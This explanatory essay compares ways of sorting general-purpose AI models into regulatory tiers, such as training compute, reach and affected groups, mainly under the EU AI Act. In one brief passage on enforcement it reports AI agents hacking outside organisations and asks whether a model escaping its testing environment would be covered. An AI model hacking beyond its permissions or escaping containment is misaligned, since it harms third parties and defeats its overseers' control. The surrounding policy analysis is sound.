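# Classifying general-purpose AI models by their impact on people, or by computing power and capability

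## General-purpose models, risk tiers and what a tier can be based on

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several governments now place extra duties on the organisations that develop the most powerful of these models, and each law needs a rule for deciding which models count. Most legislators have chosen computing power, so a developer that uses more than a set amount in training takes on the extra duties. Critics would rather consider how many people a model reaches after release, which groups it affects, and whether it is used in settings such as hiring or medicine. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has elements of both approaches, and much of the dispute is about its wording.

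### Models, systems and purposes

The Act distinguishes an AI model from the AI systems that use it. For example, an education company might use a model to build a tutor that explains fractions to eleven-year-olds, a software firm might use the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and the model's developer might use it to run a public chatbot. Under the Act, these products are three AI systems that use one AI model.

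The boundary between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

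Two cases show why the distinction between a model and a system matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of the system had led the model to produce the obscene output. In Italy in 2023, the data protection authority banned the ChatGPT system over personal data that OpenAI had used to train the GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI got the service reinstated by adding disclosures, but these did not remove any personal data that may already have been embedded in the model.

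The AI Act attaches duties to both models and systems. Under Article 3, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its own work. The software firm is therefore the provider of the hiring tool, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The model's developer is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. According to a recital in the Act, the duties for the model then apply in addition to those for the system. The job applicant is affected by the software but may never use it.

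General-purpose models were added to the Act late and fitted it badly. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin explained in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) that the Commission's draft of April 2021 assumed a system has a purpose, from which a regulator can judge whether it poses a low or a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That works for the hiring tool but poorly for the chatbot, because any manager can paste a pile of CVs into it. Even a product built for a narrow purpose may be used for others. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3, whose players found prompts that gave them the whole range of GPT-3's abilities. An early attempt to include general-purpose systems in the law was so broad that, on their reading, it might have covered simple linear regression.

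Legislators eventually added a separate chapter for models, which applies regardless of what the products built on them are for. They also kept the purpose-based rules for high-risk systems, but those do not apply yet. A legislative package called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

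### Four things a tier can rest on

A tier is a class of models whose providers share the same legal duties. The usual way to sort models into tiers is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that measures above a set value gets more scrutiny. In American banking law, for example, banks with at least $250 billion in assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely.

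For AI models, the report distinguishes four kinds of quantity that a threshold could use.

A tier can be based on **properties of the developer**, such as headcount or revenue. California's law has a tier of this kind. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. A company must have trained a model with enough computing power to count as a "frontier developer", so the revenue test applies only to companies that already meet a compute test.

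A tier can be based on the **resources spent on the model**, above all training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to complete them, and ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days. For language models, engineers often estimate training compute (C) with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes out just above 10^25 FLOP.

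A regulator can base a tier on a model's tested properties. It could, for example, set a maximum score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and count any model that scores higher as a possible aid to cyberattacks. The report's legal example is American consumer law, under which laboratories test children's products for lead and the limit is 100 parts per million in any accessible part.

**Impact on society.** The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. The Commission added ChatGPT to this tier on 31 August 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Impact also depends on the type of use, and the California report counts factors such as a model's role in decisions about jobs, housing, health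 care or criminal justice.

None of these quantities measures risk directly. Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides them at a single point, and legislators tend to choose quantities they can count. Training compute is an especially indirect measure because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for harm. The report recommends starting from the purpose of the law. Test results fit best if the aim is to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, and a measure of impact fits best if the concern is disruption from mass adoption. This advice is hard to apply to the AI Act, which has both aims.

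### How the AI Act picks out its upper tier

The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Reach and harm therefore count only when the risk comes from high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever someone trains a more capable model.

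The recitals, a non-binding preamble that guides interpretation, give reach more weight. According to Recital 110 in the European Commission's edition, systemic risks increase with both "model capabilities and model reach". Some of the risks it lists depend heavily on what a model can do, including major accidents, help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. It also lists discriminatory content, disinformation and loss of privacy, which can come from a mediocre model that very many people use. Recital 111 goes further and treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

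The operative rule is in Article 51, again as the European Commission publishes it, and it offers two routes into the tier.

The capability route, Article 51(1)(a), covers any model with high-impact capabilities, which the provider or regulator is to evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The article doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in this total, and describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

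Once a model crosses the threshold, the next steps are nearly automatic. Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, the provider can contest this by submitting evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it poses no systemic risk despite having them. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission has not had to decide anything at this point.

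Under the designation route, Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides on an individual model. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those set out in the capability route, taking into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces on its *Annex XIII* page.

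| Point | What the Commission must consider | What it measures | Figure in the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Size of the model | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Resources | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy use | Resources | None (10^25 FLOP is in Article 51) |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Properties of the model | None |
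| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Tested properties of the model | None |
| (f) | High impact on the EU's internal market due to reach | Impact | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Impact | None |

Points (a) to (c) overlap a good deal, since multiplying parameters by tokens gives most of the compute figure. Two other points concern impact, and one of them sets a threshold of 10,000 business users. Reaching that threshold creates a presumption about point (f) only, which the Commission then weighs with the other six points. Unlike crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it gives the provider nothing to notify and leaves its duties unchanged. There is no threshold for end users, and no criterion concerns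 who they are or what they use the model for. Impact therefore has no effect until the Commission chooses to act on it, and it is open to argument whether reach alone would justify a designation.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model this way so far. Its announcement of the start of enforcement in August 2026 names none, although Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it current. Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that an internal Commission document from February had lowered the priority of the criteria for designation in the year's work. The clearest hint of how the Commission might use its discretion is in its guidance on AI agents, which names autonomy and tool use as factors that "can be decisive". Both belong to point (e), on capability. A provider whose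 model was designated could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons.

### What the upper tier requires, and who enforces it

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties benefit companies that build on the model. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide for the education sector, highlights the information that such a company, like the maker of the tutor, can demand from the provider.

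According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse. As the California report notes, the Act exempts open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk.

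The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

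The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and every level of access the provider gives its own employees, and it can have the provider switch off logging so the provider cannot watch the evaluation. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to answer them.

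The Act's first enforcement test concerns conduct before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Under Recital 110, systemic risk can arise along "the entire lifecycle of the model". But the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On a strict reading, a developer could train a model far beyond 10^25 FLOP and have no upper-tier duties for it until release.

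## The case for tiers based on how widely a model is used

Under the AI Act, a provider can usually tell before training whether its model will be in the upper tier, because that depends mainly on how much computing power the training will use. The main alternative is to classify models after people start using them. A model would face stricter rules once it had a large effect on society, and a model that hardly anyone used could stay in the lower tier however much its developer had spent on it.

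Rishi Bommasani defended this idea at length in *Drawing Lines*, an essay from November 2023. Bommasani is Society Lead at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and "foundation model" means roughly what the EU AI Act calls a general-purpose model. President Biden had just issued an executive order with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and EU negotiators were still arguing about whether the Act should have tiers for these models.

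### Inputs and effects

Governments regulate a technology because of what it does to people, so Bommasani argues that the models with the greatest demonstrated impact or harm deserve the most scrutiny. Sorting models by another quantity requires evidence that it tracks impact, and Bommasani found none for compute. Researchers had shown that more compute makes a language model better at predicting the next word, but not that compute predicts how a model will do on tests for risky behaviour, let alone how it will affect society.

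Compute also doesn't reflect how a model is distributed. When Bommasani wrote, Google kept its language model Gopher entirely in-house, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 over the internet, and Meta let people download Llama 2. These choices had a large effect on who used each model, but a FLOP count doesn't include them. What people do with a model also matters, and a regulator can't learn that from the training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that people could in theory use such models in almost any field, but that usage of Claude, for example, clusters in software development and technical writing.

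A single compute threshold also works poorly across different kinds of model. Image generators take much less compute to train than language models, yet Bommasani points to direct evidence that one of them, Stable Diffusion, contributed to AI-generated pornography. A threshold high enough to single out the most notable language models would miss Stable Diffusion, and lowering it to include Stable Diffusion would also bring in many more language models. The American executive order had a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than its main one, for models trained mainly on biological data. A threshold based on impact, such as a million users, needs no such adjustment because it can apply equally to models that produce text, images or protein sequences.

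That neutrality has a drawback that Bommasani does not discuss. A protein model might have a few thousand users, nearly all of them biologists, and never come near a threshold based on reach. A user count is the wrong measure if the concern is what one of those users could make with the model.

Bommasani considers two other bases for tiers, the developer's headcount and the model's test results, and favors neither. Headcount is a poor guide because start-ups such as OpenAI had built some of the most influential models. It would also wrongly catch large firms that train a narrow model as a sideline. Test results looked more promising, but Bommasani, who helped design the well-known benchmark HELM, thought that tests in 2023 were not yet good enough to use in law.

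The essay acknowledges drawbacks to measuring impact instead of compute. Engineers know how to count compute, and developers can estimate it before they start building a model. A model has no impact until it has been on the market for some time, so a rule based on impact does not help a regulator who wants to influence how the developer builds it. The developer also cannot easily predict its duties. A grace period would ease the developer's problem but not the regulator's.

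Bommasani worried more about how to count use. In 2023 most people used these models through other companies' products. A regulator could count the products or add up their users. But Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley both relied on GPT-4, and the total would give a language learner at one the same weight as a user at the other. No one had built the means to do either count, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see who runs it. Direct use through chatbots has since become common, and the Commission was able to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on the basis of its reach. Little is still known about use through other products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers in which downstream impact was the least transparent area, with an average score of 15 percent.

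The European Parliament wanted providers to enter both foundation models and high-risk AI systems in a public database. Bommasani suggested that the provider of each high-risk system also name the models inside it. Officials could then count the systems that depended on a given model and the high-risk areas they covered, much as Google Scholar counts the papers that cite an earlier one. This would work for open-weight models too, because the information comes from whoever built the product. As Bommasani acknowledges, it would miss every system outside the high-risk list. That is a large gap, because a general chatbot that millions of people consult about homework, illness and elections would normally not be counted. Perhaps for this reason, the essay allows for rules that use compute as one criterion among several.

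### A two-tier proposal for the AI Act

Two weeks later, Bommasani and four Stanford colleagues turned the argument into proposed terms for the Act in *Towards compromise*, published by Stanford CRFM. One of the four, Marietje Schaake, had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years. Negotiations had stalled by then. Parliament wanted binding requirements, the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council favoured two tiers, and France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" and little else. Bommasani and his colleagues were looking for terms that all sides might accept, and they said plainly that they would write a different law in ideal conditions.

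Every model from a commercial or well-resourced provider would start in a generic tier, with exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. The provider would register the model in a public EU database and publish a report on its data sources, the compute and energy used to develop it, its capabilities and limitations, its test results and its foreseeable risks. The provider would have to explain why it had left any risk unmitigated. The report would also list the model's distribution channels, the member states where it was available, and the uses that the provider allowed or banned. The compute figure would have no bearing on the model's tier. The proposal includes a cost estimate for each item, and all are low, mostly because developers already record the information for their own purposes.

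A model would move to the high-impact tier once it had shown significant impact on society. Its provider would then have to:

- publish the behaviour it permits and prohibits in the model, its risk-management policies, and results on risk categories that the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) would set;
- check training data for suitability and bias;
- protect the model's weights against theft;
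- run adversarial tests and report the results to the AI Office;
- give independent auditors access;
- build in safeguards against illegal output;
- reduce energy use and keep records of it;
- report harms to a central government platform.

Some of these duties are poorly suited to a tier that applies only after release. Checks on training data are most useful before training, and someone could steal a model's weights before the model is widely used. In practice, the data rules would mainly affect the provider's next model.

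The authors did not propose a figure for the threshold, because developers disclosed too little about use for anyone to choose one sensibly. They wanted the Act to require a threshold based on demonstrated impact, and to let the AI Office set the number and change it quickly. They listed seven quantities that could stand in for impact.

| Stand-in for impact | Where the figure would come from |
|---|---|
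| Customers or organisations that pay for the model | The provider already knows it |
| AI applications built on the model | Providers and distributors together, or market surveillance |
| High-risk AI systems built on the model | The EU database, if entries name the underlying model |
| Users of all AI systems built on the model | Providers and distributors together, or market surveillance |
| Users of high-risk AI systems built on the model | The EU database, if entries name the underlying model |
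| High-risk areas that those systems cover | The EU database, if entries name the underlying model |
| Queries sent to the model | Providers and distributors together, or market surveillance |

The easiest figure to obtain is among the weakest, because an open-weight model can have enormous influence and no paying customers. Query counts can overstate influence, since a single automated process can send millions of queries without affecting anyone. The three measures that involve high-risk systems reflect where a model is used as well as how much, so they are closer to what most people mean by impact. But all seven measures count use rather than damage. In this proposal, "demonstrated impact" means that many people or important systems depend on a model, and showing that dependence on this scale is dangerous requires a further argument.

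The paper also allowed that the law might accept other metrics if no one could measure impact well enough by the time the Act applied. That is roughly what happened. When the Council and Parliament reached agreement later that December, they set an automatic threshold for compute and included user numbers only among the criteria for designation.

### Small biases and millions of users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, asked which dangers exist only because a particular model has many users. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, excluding people who only read an article it wrote. They wrote as part of a pool of 15 outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, and their conclusions are not the Commission's position.

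Supporters of tiers based on how widely a model is used argue that a chat assistant influences what information its users see and how it frames that information. Over time, this can slightly change what a user knows and believes. The effect stays slight if the model has few users, but across millions of users the same small effects add up to a change in society.

They give four examples:

- A model with a political bias argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, and sways some of the people who ask.
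- A model with a gender bias fills the stories it writes with stereotypes. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would not catch this, because they cover areas such as hiring and lending.
- A model that leans towards American norms makes cultures more alike and serves less-represented groups worse.
- A model gives misleading answers about climate change, and some users come away with false beliefs.

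None of these requires a model at the frontier. Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases.

The more widely a model is used, the more people its slant can affect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot's slant changes the mind of one user in a thousand on some public question. That is ten people if the chatbot has 10,000 users and 45,000 people if it has 45 million. All of them have moved in the same direction, whereas the slants of 45,000 teachers or journalists would differ and partly cancel out. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes the same problem further along the supply chain, where a bias in one model used by hundreds of products can turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

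Röttger and colleagues contrast these harms with the ones that usually justify an upper tier. A very capable model might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack, but experts disagree about how likely that is and how bad it would be. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach by itself does not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but so many people already use these models that the harms from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". Those harms also come from ordinary, well-meant use, whereas the dangers of capability have more to do with deliberate misuse, so a regulator would need different methods to find and reduce each kind.

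The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a mild but nearly certain harm could in principle outrank an unlikely disaster. The study doesn't show that it does. It infers that the effects must be accumulating because models have biases and huge numbers of people use them, but it doesn't measure how far any chatbot has shifted opinion in any population. An almost certain harm can still be very small, so without an estimate of the harm's size, the comparison with catastrophic risk remains open.

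The paper stops short of saying that the Commission should use reach to classify models. It raises three cautions without weighing them against the benefits.

One objection is that a reach criterion would burden more providers and could draw attention away from the dangers of frontier models. How much this matters depends on how many widely used models fall below the compute threshold, and there is little public information on that. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would probably have qualified under either criterion. The authors expect a handful of models to account for most use and suggest a trigger in the millions of users, so a reach criterion might well add only a few models.

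They also warn of political controversy, since some governments regard bias as a social or political question rather than a technical safety one. This seems the most serious of the three. An official enforcing a rule against political slant has to decide what counts as a balanced answer about, say, AI regulation. Rules on biological weapons don't raise a comparable problem, because almost everyone agrees that a model should not help make them.

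The remaining worry is that the Commission would need both people who can assess dangerous capabilities and people who can assess effects on society, and it may not have enough of either.

Placing a popular but biased model in the upper tier might also do little about its bias. Providers can show that they meet the tier's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. When Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft, the four risks it singled out all came from frontier capabilities, and discrimination appeared in a secondary list. They still thought the duties general enough to be useful, since a provider's risk report can include tests for bias. The final Code of July 2025 kept the emphasis on frontier capabilities. According to Hacker and colleagues, the risks it specifies are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear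 weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and a provider has to consider fundamental rights only in a more general step, when it looks for other risks. A provider could thus enter the tier because of its model's reach and then spend most of its effort on dangers that the model does not pose. The Digital Services Act avoids this mismatch by selecting platforms by their number of users and then requiring them to assess the kinds of harm that large audiences make worse, such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health and children.

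### Whether reach alone can put a model in the upper tier

To act on these concerns today, the Commission would need to designate a widely used model that is less capable than the most advanced ones. Lawyers can find support in the AI Act both for and against its power to do so.

The case for a broad power begins with recital 111, where the word "or" makes reach an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The recital also suggests that thresholds could take account of how many users a model may affect. Article 51, which is binding, mentions "capabilities or an impact", and Annex XIII includes user numbers. Röttger and colleagues conclude from these passages that taking reach into account is legally feasible, although they propose it as one criterion among others.

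The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2025), a set of questions and answers, accepts that less advanced models can also pose systemic risk, and gives reach as one possible reason. Its only examples of systemic risk, however, are weapons and loss of control. The previous version, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), had also listed discrimination and disinformation at scale.

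The case against tiers based on how widely a model is used rests on Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A popular model that is well behind the frontier has no such capabilities, so on a literal reading it cannot pose a systemic risk. Recital 111 also supports these tiers less than it first appears to, because the sentence containing the "or" begins by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Article 51 refers to an impact equivalent to "those set out in point (a)", but point (a) mentions only capabilities, so the Commission has no stated impact to compare with.

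Hacker and colleagues would like the Act to cover more models, but they conclude that it requires high-impact capabilities. Their analysis turns on the words "specific to", which they think could mean three things:

- **The type of risk is unique to the most advanced models.** This would exclude a great deal, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Help with biological weapons would count if frontier models gave an attacker much more of it than older ones.
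- **The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it.** Writing text would be enough, so discrimination and false statements would easily qualify.

They prefer the last of these but believe the middle one prevails. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and to the 10^25 threshold, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted. They find the same assumption in the Code of Practice and in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

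On that reading, if an older model with 50 million users is about as biased as the newest ones, its bias is not a systemic risk, however much harm it does in total. False statements are even harder to classify as systemic, because newer models tend to make fewer of them, and Hacker and colleagues see at best a narrow argument for including them. They think discrimination is more likely to qualify, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. That argument considers how widely a model is used, but only to help classify a risk from models already at the frontier.

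They regard this outcome as a mistake in the law. A model can drop out of the definition because a competitor has released a better one, even though its users and its harms have not changed. A platform does not lose its status under the Digital Services Act because a rival has better technology. They would separate two questions that the AI Act combines. The law would first define systemic risk by the scale and seriousness of harm, whatever model it came from. It would then say openly which models have to meet the upper tier's duties. Legislators could still choose a compute or capability threshold for that purpose, to spare small firms or to give everyone a clear rule, without having to pretend that other models pose no systemic risk.

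The narrow reading also has a weakness, because it gives the words "or an impact" in Article 51 almost no effect, and courts are generally reluctant to read a statute that way. The European Commission's explanations do not resolve the matter. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, designation exists for models whose capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models, even if they fall below the compute threshold. Yet a provider above the threshold can avoid the tier by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and a provider whose model the Commission had designated for reach alone would surely cite that rule in its defence. It could also exploit the vagueness of Annex XIII. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act does not explain how to weigh the annex's criteria against one another or whether the Commission must apply them all.

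Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, and it is unlikely to rule until the Commission designates a model and the provider sues. The Commission's legal case would be strongest for a model that has a very large audience and is only slightly less capable than the most advanced models, because it could then rely on both capability and reach. It may see no need to designate the model behind a popular chatbot, now that it has used the Digital Services Act for ChatGPT. That law is much less useful for a model that reaches the public through hundreds of other companies' products, none of which has 45 million users.

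## The case for tiers based on who is affected and where

A count of users leaves out many of the people a model affects. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system exists for that purpose or lacks adequate safeguards against it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons, which describe such images as abuse of women in particular. Most of the women shown in these images have probably never used the system that generated them.

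A user count also gives every user equal weight. A wrong date does little harm to an adult writing a pub quiz, but if a companion app built on the same model tells a thirteen-year-old with an eating disorder how to skip meals unnoticed, the damage may last for years. On this view, a tier should depend on who encounters a model and what is at stake for them.

California's governor made the best-known statement of this case in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The bill he vetoed would have required developers of large models, identified by the cost and computing power of their training, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, took part in critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also argued that it would have imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while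 smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

The argument is weaker against SB 1047 than against other laws. That bill was about catastrophes, and where people use a model is a poor guide to their risk, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask in an ordinary chat window. The setting matters much more for discrimination, bad medical advice or harm to children. Newsom also proposed no rule to replace the one he rejected. The frontier model law that California adopted a year later uses the compute and revenue tests described earlier, and neither depends on where people use the model.

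### The factors in the AI Act

The AI Act already lists the factors that such a rule would need, but the list is for AI systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* lists the eight sensitive areas that Annex III covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit scoring and health care), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. The annex sets no minimum number of users, so even a hiring tool with a single customer can be high-risk.

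Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the annex. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* page lists eleven criteria the Commission must consider, most of which fit under six headings.

| Factor | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Number exposed | How much people use the system or are likely to use it, and whether the harm could affect many of them |
| Likelihood | Harm so far, or serious concerns in reports to authorities; how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it |
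| Severity | How intense the harm could be, and whether the system processes sensitive data such as health records |
| Reversibility | How easily someone can correct the outcome |
| Vulnerability | Whether people are in a weak position towards the deployer because of status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age; whether the harm falls disproportionately on one group |
| Dependence on the outcome | Whether people can realistically opt out |

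Under the entry on reversibility, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, even if an official can change it with one click. For example, someone wrongly refused a benefit may win it on appeal but may have lost their home by then.

The remaining criteria are the system's intended purpose, the benefits of using it, and whether existing EU law prevents the harm or offers redress. Benefits belong in the assessment because restricting a system can also hurt the people it serves. A disabled person who depends on an AI tool to deal with public offices is vulnerable to its mistakes and would also suffer without it.

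Article 7 doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set a passing score. The Commission has to judge whether the new use is at least as risky as those already on the list. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas. None of these covers friendship or emotional support, so the Commission could not add companion chatbots as such, however risky it found them under the criteria. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add them.

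### What a weighted total hides

Suppose a regulator wanted to turn these factors into a single score for each model. An obvious method is to multiply the number of people exposed (N) by the probability that each comes to harm in a year (p), the severity of the harm (s) and a weight for vulnerability (v), and to add up the results for every group that uses the model:

H = N × p × s × v

All the numbers in this example are invented. Model A runs an office assistant for 40 million adults, and one in a thousand of them loses money each year because of a bad answer. Model B runs a companion app for 200,000 children, and one in a hundred develops a mental health problem that needs treatment. The regulator rates the second harm ten times as severe and gives children double weight.

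| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 40,000,000 adults | 200,000 children |
| Probability of harm in a year | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| People harmed | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Severity | 1 | 10 |
| Vulnerability weight | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total per person exposed | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The totals are equal, so any threshold based on them puts both models in the same tier. Yet Model A harms twenty times as many people, and the average child on Model B bears 200 times the weighted harm of the average adult on Model A. The remedies would also differ, since Model A's provider should probably make the model's answers more accurate, while Model B's provider may have to redesign the app or close it to children.

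The tie also depends on the weights. Without the vulnerability weight, Model B's total falls to 20,000, and with a weight of three it rises to 60,000. Ending the severity scale at five instead of ten would also halve the total, although nothing would change for the children. Uncertainty about the facts matters even more. If the probability for Model B could be anything from one in 300 to three in 100, its total could range from about 13,000 to 120,000.

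Another risk is counting vulnerability twice. Children may be more likely to come to harm, which p already reflects, and may suffer more when they do, which s reflects. A separate weight for children is then justified only by a moral judgement that the same harm matters more when it happens to a child. Many people would accept that judgement, but a legislature should make it openly and not leave it to whoever designs the scoring sheet.

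A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a second limit, on the harm per person in any identifiable group. With a limit of 0.1, Model B would be in the upper tier even if it had 500 users. A per-person limit is closer to how Annex III works, and it explains why a law might cover a hiring tool with a single customer.

### Laws that sort by setting or group

Canada's federal government uses a scoring sheet of this kind for automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers tools that departments use to make administrative decisions about clients, or assessments related to those decisions. Before using such a tool, a department must complete the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. The score puts the project in one of four levels, from Level I (little or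 no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The level determines what the department must do, including the type of peer review and how far people must take part in the decisions.

The score depends heavily on how the sheet allots points. Of the 169 available, up to 55 come from questions about data, 52 from questions about impact, and only 8 from the type of decision. A project with full marks for impact and decision and none elsewhere would score 36 percent, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would have that profile, but it is odd that sensitive data can add more to an impact score than the impact itself. A department that can't answer a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer makes a project look safer. In an earlier version of the guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat used a simpler principle, describing decisions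 at the lowest level as reversible and brief, and those at the highest as irreversible and perpetual.

Canada's approach works partly because each department knows which decision it is automating and whom the decision affects. The developer of a general-purpose model usually knows neither.

South Korea applies a similar idea to private companies. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact AI", which Digital Today describes as AI in areas that could significantly affect people's lives or rights, including energy, health care and recruitment. The ministry in charge is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce.

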